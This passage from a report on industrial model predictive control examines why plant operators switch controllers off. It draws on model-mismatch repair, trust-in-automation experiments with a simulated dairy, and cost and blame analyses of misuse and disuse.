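These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In the furnace example, an engineer who checked the limits would find a clamp and call it an operability problem, while one who tested the model would find its gain wrong by a factor of two. Both would be right, and a survey that allowed only one answer would record whichever problem the respondent noticed first. Mismatch in an abandoned controller is also weak evidence that mismatch caused the abandonment, because every controller has some. None of these sources compares the mismatch in abandoned controllers with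 that in controllers still in use, which would be better evidence.

The most likely explanation is that drift starts the decline and a lack of engineering support then leads operators to abandon the controller. The repair of the hydrocracker controller at BP's Grangemouth refinery fits this. The site didn't want a complete new test because of the cost, the time and the extra work for staff. According to Desborough and Miller, an outside expert examined the controller closely, and after a limited test the site could keep most of the old model.

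### Re-testing and adaptive control

Plants have good reason to put off updating a controller's models, because the work is slow and expensive. Engineers traditionally move each MV in steps and record how the plant responds. Kano and Ogawa write that such a plant test sometimes takes two weeks. Around 2000, Desborough and Miller put the engineering cost at $250 to $1,000 for each model linking one input to one output. At that rate, a controller with 400 such models would have cost $100,000 to $400,000, not counting software or disrupted production.

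Automatic closed-loop testing is cheaper because the controller stays on while software adds small steps to its moves. Forbes and colleagues describe such a test on a Saudi Aramco refinery's reformer, which makes high-octane gasoline components. The software moved seven inputs at once and finished in about four days, much faster than the original test.

*An industrial case study on the combined identification and offset-free control* (Kuntz, Downs and colleagues, 2023) describes a shorter test on a smaller controller, for a reactor at Eastman Chemical in Tennessee. Over about eight hours, the team changed the setpoints in eight half-hour pulses, with half an hour of rest after each, and used the data to build a new model. The old model had wrongly predicted that the temperature would reach some of its setpoints. With the new one, the average tracking cost, which is roughly the squared temperature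 error, fell by 38%, so the typical error fell by about 21%. The team tested each model on a different day, so some of the difference could come from different disturbances. They also updated the part of the controller that estimates disturbances, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that update from that of the new model.

Closed-loop tests need a working controller, so they are most useful before operators give up on it. Plants could also save money by finding out which models are wrong before running the tests. Mittermaier and colleagues tried a method that estimates the ratio of the plant's response to the model's. For a slow, steady change, this is the ratio in the first column of the furnace table. In simulations of a grinding mill, the method could identify gains that had changed sign. The method needs setpoints that move enough to reveal the plant's response, and they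 may not when the plant is running steadily.

Adaptive MPC would go further by detecting mismatch, running a test and installing a new model automatically. In 2015, Forbes and colleagues thought better testing had brought this closer, but they still wanted an engineer to check the result. The software didn't always estimate delays correctly, and an engineer who doesn't know why a model changed will struggle to support it. If a fuel valve starts to stick, for example, adaptive software might fit a new model to the fault when the valve needs repair. Forbes and colleagues also doubted that most chemical plants change quickly enough to need fast automatic adaptation.

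Adaptation could give operators another reason for distrust, because a controller that changes its own model may react differently to the same disturbance from one month to the next. Of the 19 Japanese companies that answered a survey question about self-tuning PID control, 17 didn't use it, and Kano and Ogawa write that engineers and operators vaguely distrusted it as a black box. In the same survey, 28% of answers about how MPC should handle changing or nonlinear processes favored switching between several fixed models, and 18% favored adding an adaptive function.

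An even simpler rule for the furnace would be to multiply the modelled gain by $100/F$, where $F$ is the feed rate in tonnes an hour. The model would then be right at both 100 and 50 tonnes an hour, and an operator could check the rule with a calculator. But the rule corrects only for a change that the engineers foresaw and the plant can measure, and it would not correct for gradual fouling of the furnace.

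## Experiments on how operators' trust falls and recovers

After engineers repair a controller, operators may leave it off because they still expect it to behave as it did before. Psychologists study such expectations as trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as a person's attitude that someone or something acting for them will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Trust is different from use, since an operator can trust a controller and still not have time to switch it on. Much of the evidence on how trust and use affect each other comes from a simulated dairy.

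### The simulated dairy

Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes on to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk is burned and goes to waste. The participant tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run empty. Pumping faster moves more milk, but the milk leaves the heater at a lower temperature unless the participant also adds steam.

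For *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt this plant to repeat the original experiments. Participants can run the pump by hand, typing in each new target flow, or switch it to automatic, which matches the pump's flow to that of the milk entering the plant. They always set the steam by hand. Lee's participants needed between 8 and 17 training sessions to learn to run the plant well.

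Muir and Moray reported the first experiments, run in the 1980s, in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). They made the pump deliver a different flow from the one requested, its display show the wrong flow, or both. Each error could be absent, constant or random, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Lee's replication, a constant error was 10% of the flow, and a random error was typically about 2%. After each run, participants rated their trust in the pump and qualities such as its competence and predictability.

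Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. A correct MPC move that looks wrong could therefore reduce operators' trust in the controller even if it does the plant no harm. An error's predictability mattered at least as much as its size. Lee and See report that a small unpredictable fault damaged trust more than a large constant one. This makes sense, because a participant who knows the pump always delivers 10% too much can ask for 91 litres to get 100, but nobody can correct for a random error in advance.

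Participants who distrusted one function of the pump also trusted its other function less, but their distrust didn't spread to other equipment. In a dairy where each automatic controller has its own switch, operators can act on such a specific judgement. With a large MPC, they often have less choice, and an operator who distrusts only its handling of one column may turn all of it off, as Boder has seen operators do.

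Participants used the automation when they trusted it and ran the pump by hand when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray report a high correlation between trust and use. They also found that participants monitored trusted automation less, so a trusted controller's mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

### A model of trust from one trial to the next

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment that followed trust over time. The dairy in the experiment had two pumps and a heater, and participants could run each manually or automatically. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. A pump stopped responding accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust had risen slowly while the pump worked, and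 it fell sharply after both faults.

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts the work for fighter pilots, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out, it is

$$T_t=0.570\,T_{t-1}-0.740\,F_t+0.296\,F_{t-1}+0.062\,P_t-0.013\,P_{t-1}$$

$T_t$ is trust after trial $t$, on a scale from 1 to 10. The first term carries forward 57% of the previous trial's trust, so trust changes gradually. $F_t$ is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for errors of 15, 20, 30 and 35% in the pump's response, or 0 if there is no fault. A fault lowers trust immediately, even if output does not fall. The positive coefficient on the previous fault, $F_{t-1}$, cancels part of the loss that the first term would otherwise carry forward. $P_t$ is the plant's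 performance as a percentage of the best possible, and good performance raises trust. The last term cancels a little of the gain from the previous trial's performance.

Suppose performance has been steady at 80%, for which the equation gives a trust of 9.1. A 30% fault then cuts performance to 60%.

| What happens next | Before | Trial with the fault | One later | Two later | Three later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
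| The fault disappears and performance returns to 80% | 9.1 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| The fault stays and performance remains at 60% | 9.1 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| The fault stays, but performance recovers to 70% and then 80% | 9.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

Much as in the third case, when a fault continued in the experiment, trust fell at first and then partly recovered as participants learned to work around it. In the equation, this recovery can come only from better performance, because a fault of the same size lowers trust by the same amount however familiar it is. The equation leaves out the possibility that people may also mind a fault less once they understand it.

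The first case looks too optimistic. The equation eventually returns trust to 9.1, but Jieun Lee notes that trust in the 1992 experiment didn't return to its earlier level. The equation also assumes that the participant has something to judge in every trial. Lee and See suggest that this assumption may be the source of the error, because a participant who has switched to manual can't see that the automatic pump is working again.

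### How a repaired controller can stay distrusted

A simpler rule, invented for illustration, shows how trust can get stuck:

$$\text{trust}=0.8\times\text{last trust}+0.2\times\text{performance}$$

Trust and performance are both on a scale of 0 to 10. An operator starts with a trust of 9 in a controller that normally performs at 9, and switches to manual whenever trust falls below 8. In one trial, performance falls to 2 and trust drops to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, so the operator switches to manual. Engineers then fix the fault.

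| | After the bad trial | One trial later | Two trials later | Ten trials later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stays on | 7.60 | 7.88 | 8.10 | 8.85 |
| Operator switches to manual | 7.60 | 7.60 | 7.60 | 7.60 |

Two good trials would have brought trust back above 8. But the operator is now running the plant in manual and can't see how the controller performs, so has no reason to revise the rating of 7.6, even if the controller would work perfectly.

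Small differences between people then have lasting effects. If a colleague's trust starts 0.6 points higher, at 9.6, it drops to 8.08 after the same bad trial. The colleague therefore leaves the controller on, and one good trial later their trust is at 8.26. Lee and See think this kind of feedback may explain why people's trust in the same automation varies so much.

Operators therefore need to see the controller work before they trust it more. Lee and See distinguish automation that supplies information, which people can check without relying on it, from automation that acts, which they can judge only by letting it act. MPC normally acts, but a plant can use it only to advise operators, as Total's refinery at Leuna does with some of its software. But an operator who ignores the advice learns only what the controller would have done, not what would have happened to the product.

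According to Lee and See, people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, so it may help to tell operators exactly what the controller can't do. Experiments also suggest that if automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust and use it less than its later performance warrants. Trust holds up better when reliability starts high and then declines, which is a reason to delay handing over a controller until its worst faults are fixed.

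Several driving-simulator experiments have found that trust recovers fully after a fault. Jieun Lee cites these and concludes that error-free experience can restore the lost trust. Drivers who resume automated driving see it work again straight away, which would explain why their trust recovers better than that of participants who leave the pump in manual.

### Does trust fall faster than it returns?

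Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which participants supervised an automated system that succeeded 20 times and failed once or twice. Participants' trust fell sharply after the failures. But with so few failures, it is hard to separate the effect of a failure from the effect of surprise.

Yang and colleagues tested 75 people with an algorithm that failed more often. Participants studied 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from the algorithm, which was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then saw whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. A failure lowered trust by more than a success raised it. Nobody could switch the algorithm off, so this result can't be due to people having too few chances to watch it.

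Trust falling faster than it recovers doesn't prove that people give bad news extra weight. The simple rule above treats good and bad trials identically, yet one bad trial lowers trust by 1.4 points and the next good one raises it by only 0.28, because a performance of 2 is much further than a 9 from what the operator expects. Similarly, if an algorithm is right 80% of the time and trust stays roughly level over the experiment, four successes have to balance each failure, so the average failure must lower trust four times as much as the average success raises it. To demonstrate a bias, an experiment would have to compare good and bad surprises of equal size.

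The result for a plant is similar either way. When a controller works well nearly all the time, another good day raises operators' trust only a little, but a bad day lowers it a lot.

Yang and colleagues also found effects that the simple rule can't produce. The algorithm's mistakes reduced trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong too, even though the algorithm had failed equally badly in both cases. Its successes raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. If operators react in the same way, a bad move that someone catches in time will reduce their trust less than one that spoils a batch, and the controller will gain the most trust by doing things that operators know they can't do themselves.

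### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who doubts the controller still has to decide whether manual control would be better. In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that participants' use of the dairy's automatic controllers depended on the difference between their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to choose manual control when their confidence was higher than their trust. In the worked example, the threshold of 8 can stand for the operator's self-confidence. An operator who rates their own manual control at 7 would have left the controller on throughout.

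The equation for use, in the form that Raeth and Reising give, is

$$A_t=\phi A_{t-1}+a\,(T_t-C_t)+b\,B+e_t$$

$A_t$ is the share of control that the person leaves to the automation in trial $t$, $T_t$ is trust, and $C_t$ is self-confidence. $B$ is general bias for or against automation, and $e_t$ is unpredictable variation. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly people repeat what they did last time. Suppose $\phi$ is 0.7, each point of trust above self-confidence adds 5 percentage points of automatic control, and the bias is zero. Someone who has been fully in manual, and whose trust is now 2 points above their self-confidence, will leave 10% of control to the automation in the next trial, 17% in the one after and 22% in the third. The share never rises above 33% unless trust rises further or self-confidence falls.

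In his University of Illinois dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) reports that a model of this kind accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results. The individual biases also matched participants' general attitudes to automation, so they weren't just numbers that made the equation fit.

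These high percentages don't measure how well trust alone predicts use, because the equation also contains self-confidence, each person's bias and what the person did last time. Somebody who always chooses manual control is easy to predict from their bias and their previous choice, without any rating of trust.

Self-confidence can also be misplaced. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation reproduced participants' own level of performance, yet participants still had more confidence in themselves. They also describe drivers using a navigation aid whose errors reduced trust and use more in a city the drivers knew than in one they didn't. An operator with twenty years on the same unit is like the driver in the familiar city, although the operator may really be better than the controller in some conditions. The plant would have to compare results to find out which performs better,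 because confidence ratings don't measure performance.

### Staying in manual until the plant fails

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that very few participants soon tried the automation when disturbances made the dairy hard to control by hand. Most kept trying to control it manually, even when this led to a catastrophic failure. This suggests that people don't simply choose whichever form of control they rate higher. Participants did switch to manual when a fault made automatic control impossible.

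Lee and Moray conclude that participants were biased toward continuing with manual control. The effort of switching doesn't explain why they stayed in manual, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as a manual command. But participants may have been too busy to think about switching, or have expected the automation to do no better with a plant already in trouble, and the keystroke count doesn't rule out either explanation.

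Victor Riley, another researcher on the use of automation, suggested a related pattern to Raeth and Reising. People who can do the job by hand and use automation mainly to save work will switch it off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it recovers. Raeth and Reising write that his experiments support this.

Differences like this add up over many faults. Suppose operators switch off a working controller in 10% of the shifts that begin with it on, but switch it back on in only 2% of the shifts that begin with it off. In the long run it will be off for 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or about 83%, of shifts, however well it works. If they switched it back on at the same 10% rate, it would be off half the time.

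The old survey figures suggest that operators in real plants are less stubborn than this. If a controller is on 86% of the time, as in the survey that Shook credited to Shell, the rate of switching back on must be about six times the rate of switching off. Operators probably switch it back on in some cases because an engineer telephones to ask why it is off, and a participant alone with a simulated dairy gets no such calls. The 86% may also leave out abandoned controllers.

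### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, tested whether people treat automation differently from a human colleague. Their participants ran a pasteurizer and could hand over the pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same program ran the pump either way. When performance declined, trust dropped quickly in both cases, but it was more closely related to the decision to hand over the pump when participants thought they were dealing with a machine.

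Lee and See report one possible explanation, that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but remain fully responsible for what a machine does. If so, the effect should be stronger in a control room, where the operator has to explain a bad batch to a supervisor.

Jieun Lee's replication had more mixed results. It involved twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, more than in the original, but Lee excluded the data from three who let the plant crash. The remaining nine used the automatic pump an average of 63.9% of the time, compared with 11.67% in Muir and Moray's experiment.

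Lee suggests that people are now more used to automation, but there are other explanations. The new participants found manual control difficult at first, which may have lowered their confidence. Lee also had to choose some of the plant's settings without complete information about the original, and the two groups came from different countries. Individuals also differed widely around the average, with three using only the automatic pump and three using only manual control. With so few people, two or three different volunteers could have changed the result a lot.

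Trust and use were still related, but only moderately. Their correlation was 0.31, so differences in trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in use. Trust correlated somewhat more strongly with the number of manual pump adjustments, at −0.48. These correlations pool 36 runs from each participant, so they rest on far less evidence than 324 independent runs would provide. They also can't show whether people use the pump because they trust it or trust it because they have watched it work.

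The type of fault mattered less than in the original experiment. A randomly wrong display lowered average trust in the pump from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale, although the pump worked no worse. Errors in the flow had no clear overall effect on trust. Some participants couldn't tell a faulty pump from a faulty display. Operators in real plants often have the same difficulty when they see a strange reading.

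The experiments disagree most clearly about how trust develops. Muir had expected people to judge a machine first by whether they can predict it, then by whether they can depend on it, and finally by faith that it will cope with situations they haven't seen. The original experiment found the reverse order, with faith first. In Lee's replication, dependability was the best predictor at every stage and accounted for between 86% and 92% of the variation in trust. Those figures are less informative than they look, because the questionnaire measured dependability as how far people could count on the pump, which is nearly the same as whether they trust it. Long, Lee and colleagues ran two more pasteurizer experiments for *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022) and didn't reproduce the original order either.

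FORRT's online atlas of replications lists only one replication of the original paper, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*. It marks that replication, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, as "failed". The label is fair for the order in which trust develops, but it would be misleading for the link between trust and use, which Lee and colleagues found again in a weaker form.

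### From students to control rooms

Researchers have practical reasons for using students and a simplified simulated dairy. Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, explain that realistic simulators are expensive, take a long time to learn, and often suit only the operators of one plant, who are few and differ in what they already know. They accept that a simpler plant may give less valid results. Their own simulator is a compromise. It models a column that separates alcohol from water, with six PID loops and screens based on a real control room, though they built it to study how people learn to handle faults. Ranjan and Kaisare's testbed, which runs under MPC, is closer still to the systems operators switch off.

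It isn't clear which way using students as subjects biases the results. In a comparison that Lee and See cite, students trusted the automation less and gave it fewer tasks than trained pilots, who knew it better. This suggests that experiments with students exaggerate people's preference for manual control. But plant operators often have years of practice in manual control, and may have less experience with the MPC than pilots have with an autopilot.

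The short length of the experiments is a bigger problem. Raeth and Reising report that the 1992 model used six-minute intervals, so 60 trials amount to six hours, or half of a twelve-hour shift. In the model, half of any remaining loss of trust disappears in a little over one trial. Nobody knows whether, in a plant, this corresponds to about seven minutes of good operation or to one more encounter with the situation that caused the fault. If a controller fails only when the cooling water is warm, an operator may wait until the next summer for that encounter.

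Performance is also much easier to judge in the dairy. In Jieun Lee's version, the screen showed participants what share of the milk they had successfully pasteurized. Operators get no such score from an MPC that saves 2% of a column's steam, and the saving is even harder to see if the feed has changed in the meantime. They can still see the handles moving and hear the alarms, so in a plant, faults may affect trust much more than performance does. Operators may also feel the loss of signs that the dairy never had. Lee and See quote an operator from a study of computerized plants who used to judge a boiler by its sound, the color of its fire and its smell, and felt uncomfortable being away from these signs.

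In a plant, unlike in the dairy experiments, one operator's trust can affect what others do. Each shift takes over the controller as the last shift left it, along with that shift's opinion of it, so an operator can keep a controller off for months without ever having seen it fail. What operators hear can also raise their trust. In an experiment on alarms that Lee and See describe, false alarms made people slower to respond, but a rumor that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this. A respected operator who speaks well of a repaired controller might therefore restore trust faster than a week of good operation would. The dairy experiments can't test this, because their participants worked alone.

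The students also had little to lose. Jieun Lee points out that they knew the plant was safe and that their pay didn't depend on how well they ran it. Riley found that people may rely less on automation when it has already proved unreliable and errors could have severe consequences. An operator who could flood a column may therefore switch off the automation sooner after a second fault than the dairy results suggest.

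There is some evidence from real workplaces that distrust affects whether operators use automation. Lee and See cite Shoshana Zuboff's observations, published in 1988, of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Jieun Lee cites a 2018 study by Balfe and colleagues, who found that predictability was an important part of professional rail operators' trust in the automation they used every day. The students in Jieun Lee's experiment cared more about whether they could count on the pump. Professionals have to anticipate what the automation will do next, which may be why they find it so hard to keep trusting a controller that makes correct but surprising moves.

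## When switching off is a mistake and when it is justified

Distrust can explain why an operator switched a controller off, but it doesn't show whether the decision was wrong. The usual terms for judging the decision come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which divides people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

| Term | Meaning | Example in a control room |
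|---|---|---|
| Use | An operator chooses to switch automation on or off | An operator switches the MPC off while a technician replaces a failed analyzer, then switches it back on |
| Misuse | People rely on automation too much | An operator stops checking a column because the MPC is on, and misses a frozen analyzer |
| Disuse | People neglect or underuse automation | An operator leaves a repaired controller off because of the trouble it caused last year |
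| Abuse | Designers or managers automate a job without due regard for how it affects people's performance | A company halves its control-room staff because the MPC copes with normal running |

"Use" covers switching a controller off as well as on, so an operator who disengages one hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The categories also overlap, because abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. After the staff cuts described in the last row, an overworked operator might leave the MPC unwatched one night and refuse to run it the next.

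Automation abuse tends to leave operators with whatever tasks the designers couldn't automate. In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt describe this on cargo ships, which once needed crews of 30 to 40 and can now sail with 8 to 12. Automation makes work on the open sea easier, so owners cut the crew, which makes the work in port harder.

### Why "off" doesn't mean disuse

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, defines disuse and misuse of automation by their results. Failing to rely on automation is disuse only if relying on it would have brought a larger gain or a smaller loss. Relying on it is misuse if manual control would have done better. Classifying an operator's choice therefore requires knowing what would have happened under the alternative, which a service factor does not measure.

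An operator is right to switch off a controller if it is broken, if it is pushing the plant the wrong way because nobody has updated its prices, or if the plant is running outside the range the controller was built for. Chemical Processing's *You Get What You Measure* says that in the last case little can be done until the controller is updated. A controller with a service factor of 60% may therefore have been used properly, if these reasons account for the other 40% of the time.

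Boder also thinks operators have a legitimate reason to switch a controller off if their shift missed the training. This case is harder to classify. If the controller is sound, the plant loses money, as it would from any other disuse. But an operator who can't tell a good move from a bad one can't supervise the controller, and whoever handed it over without training that shift made the mistake.

### The cost threshold

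Suppose that running a unit by hand for one shift forgoes $700 of profit, and that a bad move by the controller costs $50,000 if nobody catches it. If the chance of such a move in a shift is $p$, leaving the controller on costs $50,000p$ on average. Switching it off pays when

$$p>\frac{700}{50{,}000}=1.4\%$$

At two shifts a day, a 1.4% chance per shift of an uncaught bad move works out to about one every five weeks. Even a controller that made no such move in 98 out of 100 shifts would be worth switching off.

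These numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), which proposes choosing between a person and a machine by the expected value of the results. That method also needs the person's error rate, which the simple threshold leaves out. If operators make an equally expensive mistake in 1% of manual shifts, switching off is justified only when the controller's risk is above 2.4%.

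The risk also depends on how closely the operator is watching, so the right decision about the same controller can differ between operators. Suppose the controller makes a bad move in 5% of shifts. An operator who catches 80% of these moves in time faces a 1% risk per shift and should leave the controller on. One who catches only half faces a 2.5% risk and should switch it off.

A warning system can help operators decide, if they pay attention to it. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say that designers often overlook how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault that would cause the $50,000 loss occurs in 1% of shifts, and an alarm detects 95% of these faults but also sounds in 5% of the shifts without one. In 10,000 shifts there would be 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. Operators who hear about five false alarms for every true one will probably start to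 ignore the alarm.

But they would be wrong to. After an alarm, the chance of a fault is 95/590, or 16%, which is more than ten times the threshold. Without an alarm it is only 0.05%. Over 100 shifts, and assuming that operators make no expensive mistakes by hand, the average costs are:

| What the operator does | Service factor | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the controller on | 100% | $50,000 |
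| Switches it off for the shift when the alarm sounds | 94% | $6,630 |
| Switches it off equally often, but at random | 94% | $51,180 |
| Leaves it off | 0% | $70,000 |

The results of the two operators with a service factor of 94% differ by more than $44,000. The operator who ignores the alarm (disuse) and leaves the controller on (misuse) has the highest service factor of all.

### Blame for upsets and for lost profit

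Both kinds of mistake lose the plant money, but the operator may have to answer only for leaving the controller on when it should be off. If that causes an upset, there are alarms in the log and perhaps a tank of bad product, and a supervisor wants to know who was on shift. The profit lost by switching off unnecessarily is much less visible, because the plant just ran a little farther from its limits than it needed to.

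Suppose the operator feels a fraction $a$ of the lost profit and a fraction $b$ of the cost of an upset. The operator's own threshold is then

$$p>\frac{a}{b}\times 1.4\%$$

If supervisors hold the operator fully responsible for upsets but for only a tenth of the lost profit, the threshold falls to 0.14%, or about one bad move a year. If the controller's risk is 1%, the plant gains an average of $200 per shift by leaving it on. But the operator's personal cost is $70 for switching it off and $500 for leaving it on, so the operator switches it off. If nobody ever asks about lost profit, $a$ is zero and any risk is a reason to choose manual. Better information about the controller wouldn't change the operator's decision, because the operator already understands the risk correctly.

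Blame can also lead operators to leave on a controller that the plant would be better off without. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators who hand all responsibility to the MPC may also blame it for every problem in the process. If an operator can pass on 95% of the blame for an upset but still feels a tenth of the lost profit, the threshold rises to 2.8%.

Nobody seems to have measured how plants divide blame between upsets and lost profit, so it isn't clear which effect is more common. Dzindolet and colleagues predict that rewards and penalties affect people's use of automation, but they don't test this in a plant. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* provides the closest evidence, describing how people unfairly blame controllers for incidents. But blaming the controller may not protect the next operator, who could have to explain why it was back on.

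Plants could make the loss more visible. Chemical Processing notes that some APC software calculates the dollars lost per hour to non-optimal operation. In its example, an operator on a twelve-hour shift would see a loss of $58 an hour.

### Operators who prefer to drive

Some engineers think this gives operators too much credit. Boder has sometimes seen operators switch off a controller simply because they like changing setpoints and watching how the process responds. He compares them to drivers who dislike cruise control. On a clear motorway with a 70 mph limit, cruise control can hold 69 mph more accurately than a driver can. The driver can take over when traffic builds up, so the possibility of a traffic jam is no reason to drive by hand on an empty road.

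At $700 a shift, leaving a sound controller off all year costs $511,000. That would be justified only if the controller would otherwise make more than ten uncaught $50,000 mistakes a year, and a controller that did so would not be sound. An operator who always chooses manual also never uses the information that would show when manual control is worthwhile.

An experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe supports the engineers' case. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether a soldier was hidden in each one. They saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, with a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who had been told the detector was far more accurate, 81% chose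 their own. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants explained such a choice by saying they trusted the detector less than themselves.

Participants had at most $5 at stake, so they may have been willing to give up a little money to follow their own judgement. Plant operators have more to lose, but their years of experience could make them more attached to manual control.

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) distinguishes three errors that operators make when choosing between automation and manual control. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realize that both are available. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how good they are. In an action error, the operator knows that the automation is better and still rejects it. An operator who has forgotten that the controller exists needs a reminder, and one who underestimates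 it needs evidence, but neither would help much with an operator who simply enjoys running the plant by hand. Boder finds that it usually helps to show such operators how the controller makes their own work easier, which suggests that some of them had misjudged it.

The engineers who report this behavior don't say how common it is, and the operators they are judging had rejected their own or their colleagues' work. A plant could check for it by comparing shifts. If three operators leave a controller on and a fourth always switches it off in similar conditions, preference is a likely explanation. If all four switch it off on hot afternoons, the controller probably has a problem then.

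Some manual operation is also useful practice. Lee and Seppelt write that skills can fade when automation does the work, and that some pilots switch off the autopilot to keep theirs. An occasional manual shift in calm conditions could be worth $700 to a plant for the same reason, though that wouldn't justify doing it every day.

### Paying for hours

Managers who want to stop disuse may reward the service factor. According to Chemical Processing, more than one operating company pays its plant staff bonuses based on how many hours the advanced controllers run, and "what you get is hours". The article compares this to the life vests on the *General Slocum*, a New York steamer that burned in 1904, killing more than 1,000 people. Inspectors weighed the vests to check that they contained enough cork, and a manufacturer had put iron bars inside its cork blocks.

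A bonus for keeping the controller on could in principle offset one-sided blame, but operators can earn the same bonus without the risk by clamping the controller. They can also keep pressing the engineer to retune it until it no longer bothers them. That is good if the engineer fixes the fault, but it is easier to make the controller so gentle that it hardly acts. Even effective utilization would not reveal this, because every limit could still be wide open.

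An auditor would struggle to prove that the tuning was too gentle. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a simple controller with one input and one output, where reasonable values of the penalty on moves range from 10 to 1,000. Chemical Processing recommends checking the controller's matrix of interactions as well. If the variables are almost independent in that matrix, the plant may have only a set of single loops "hidden inside a mysterious box".

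Such a bonus fits Parasuraman and Riley's description of abuse if managers impose it without asking why operators switch the controller off. Those managers treat the operator's decision as the problem and leave the real fault unrepaired. A target that leads to a repair is different. In Control Global's *The Route to Model Predictive Control Success*, an engineer whose company reports MPC performance to its managers says someone has to screen the figures for bad data and review them before they are reported. That review could also establish whether the controller should have been on.

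Forbidding manual control is a more extreme form of the same policy. In January 1996 a Washington Metro train failed to stop at its last station, ran about 470 feet into a rail yard and hit a parked train. Its operator died, according to the 1996 report on the crash by the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, an online summary of Parasuraman and Riley's paper, classes a collision like this as abuse because a policy of refusing manual control in bad weather contributed to it. Most plants let operators switch the MPC off, which protects them against this kind of policy. A bonus leaves the switch in place but discourages operators from using it.

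### Leaving everything to the controller

If an operator leaves the MPC on and stops watching it, the plant's service factor will be excellent, but the controller may keep running on bad information. Lee and Seppelt describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system lost its satellite signal and began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the crew followed the chart on the screen, despite lights on the shore and changes in the color of the water, until the ship ran aground. Some MPC products similarly replace a failed measurement with the model's prediction. The screen still shows a plausible number, and an operator who doesn't notice the substitution may trust it for the rest of the shift.

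People watch automation less carefully when they have other work. The online summary describes a flight simulation in which participants who monitored the engines manually detected more than 70% of malfunctions. They detected far fewer when automation did this job and they had other tasks, but almost all malfunctions when monitoring was their only task. They were least watchful when the automation's reliability never varied.

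A controller can become more dangerous as it improves if the operator monitors it less closely. Suppose engineers reduce its bad moves from 5% of shifts to 3%, but the operator now catches only 50% of them instead of 80%. The risk of an uncaught bad move rises from 1% to 1.5%, which is above the threshold for switching off. According to the summary, people monitor a task better after it has been briefly returned to manual control.

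The same person can be prone to both misuse and disuse. In a second experiment with the soldier photographs, participants saw the detector's answer before giving their own. They were wrong 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that misuse was more likely than disuse. But that conclusion depends on how the errors are counted. If those rates held for a detector that was right 90% of the time, people would make about 12 errors per 100 photographs by rejecting correct answers and only 3 by accepting wrong ones.

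An MPC operator faces both situations. Deciding whether to run the controller at the start of a shift resembles choosing whose answers will earn the coupons, while supervising it afterwards resembles seeing the detector's answer first. An operator might reject a good controller, then miss its mistakes after a supervisor insists on switching it on.

### How later research refined the framework

Parasuraman and Riley admit that people differ so much that it is hard to predict who will use automation. The framework is more useful for describing a decision afterwards than for predicting it. Dzindolet and colleagues add that an aid's reliability means little without something to compare it with, such as the operator's own performance.

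Lee and See also point out that treating reliance on automation as on or off is a simplification, because people rely on it by degrees. For example, an operator who doubts the controller's upper limit for reflux and lowers it by 5% may be using the controller very well.

Lee and Seppelt distinguish reliance, how far people depend on automation to do a job, from compliance, how far it changes their response to a situation. An operator who ignores a fault alarm and leaves the MPC on relies heavily on the controller but doesn't comply with the alarm, so measuring only reliance would miss the problem.

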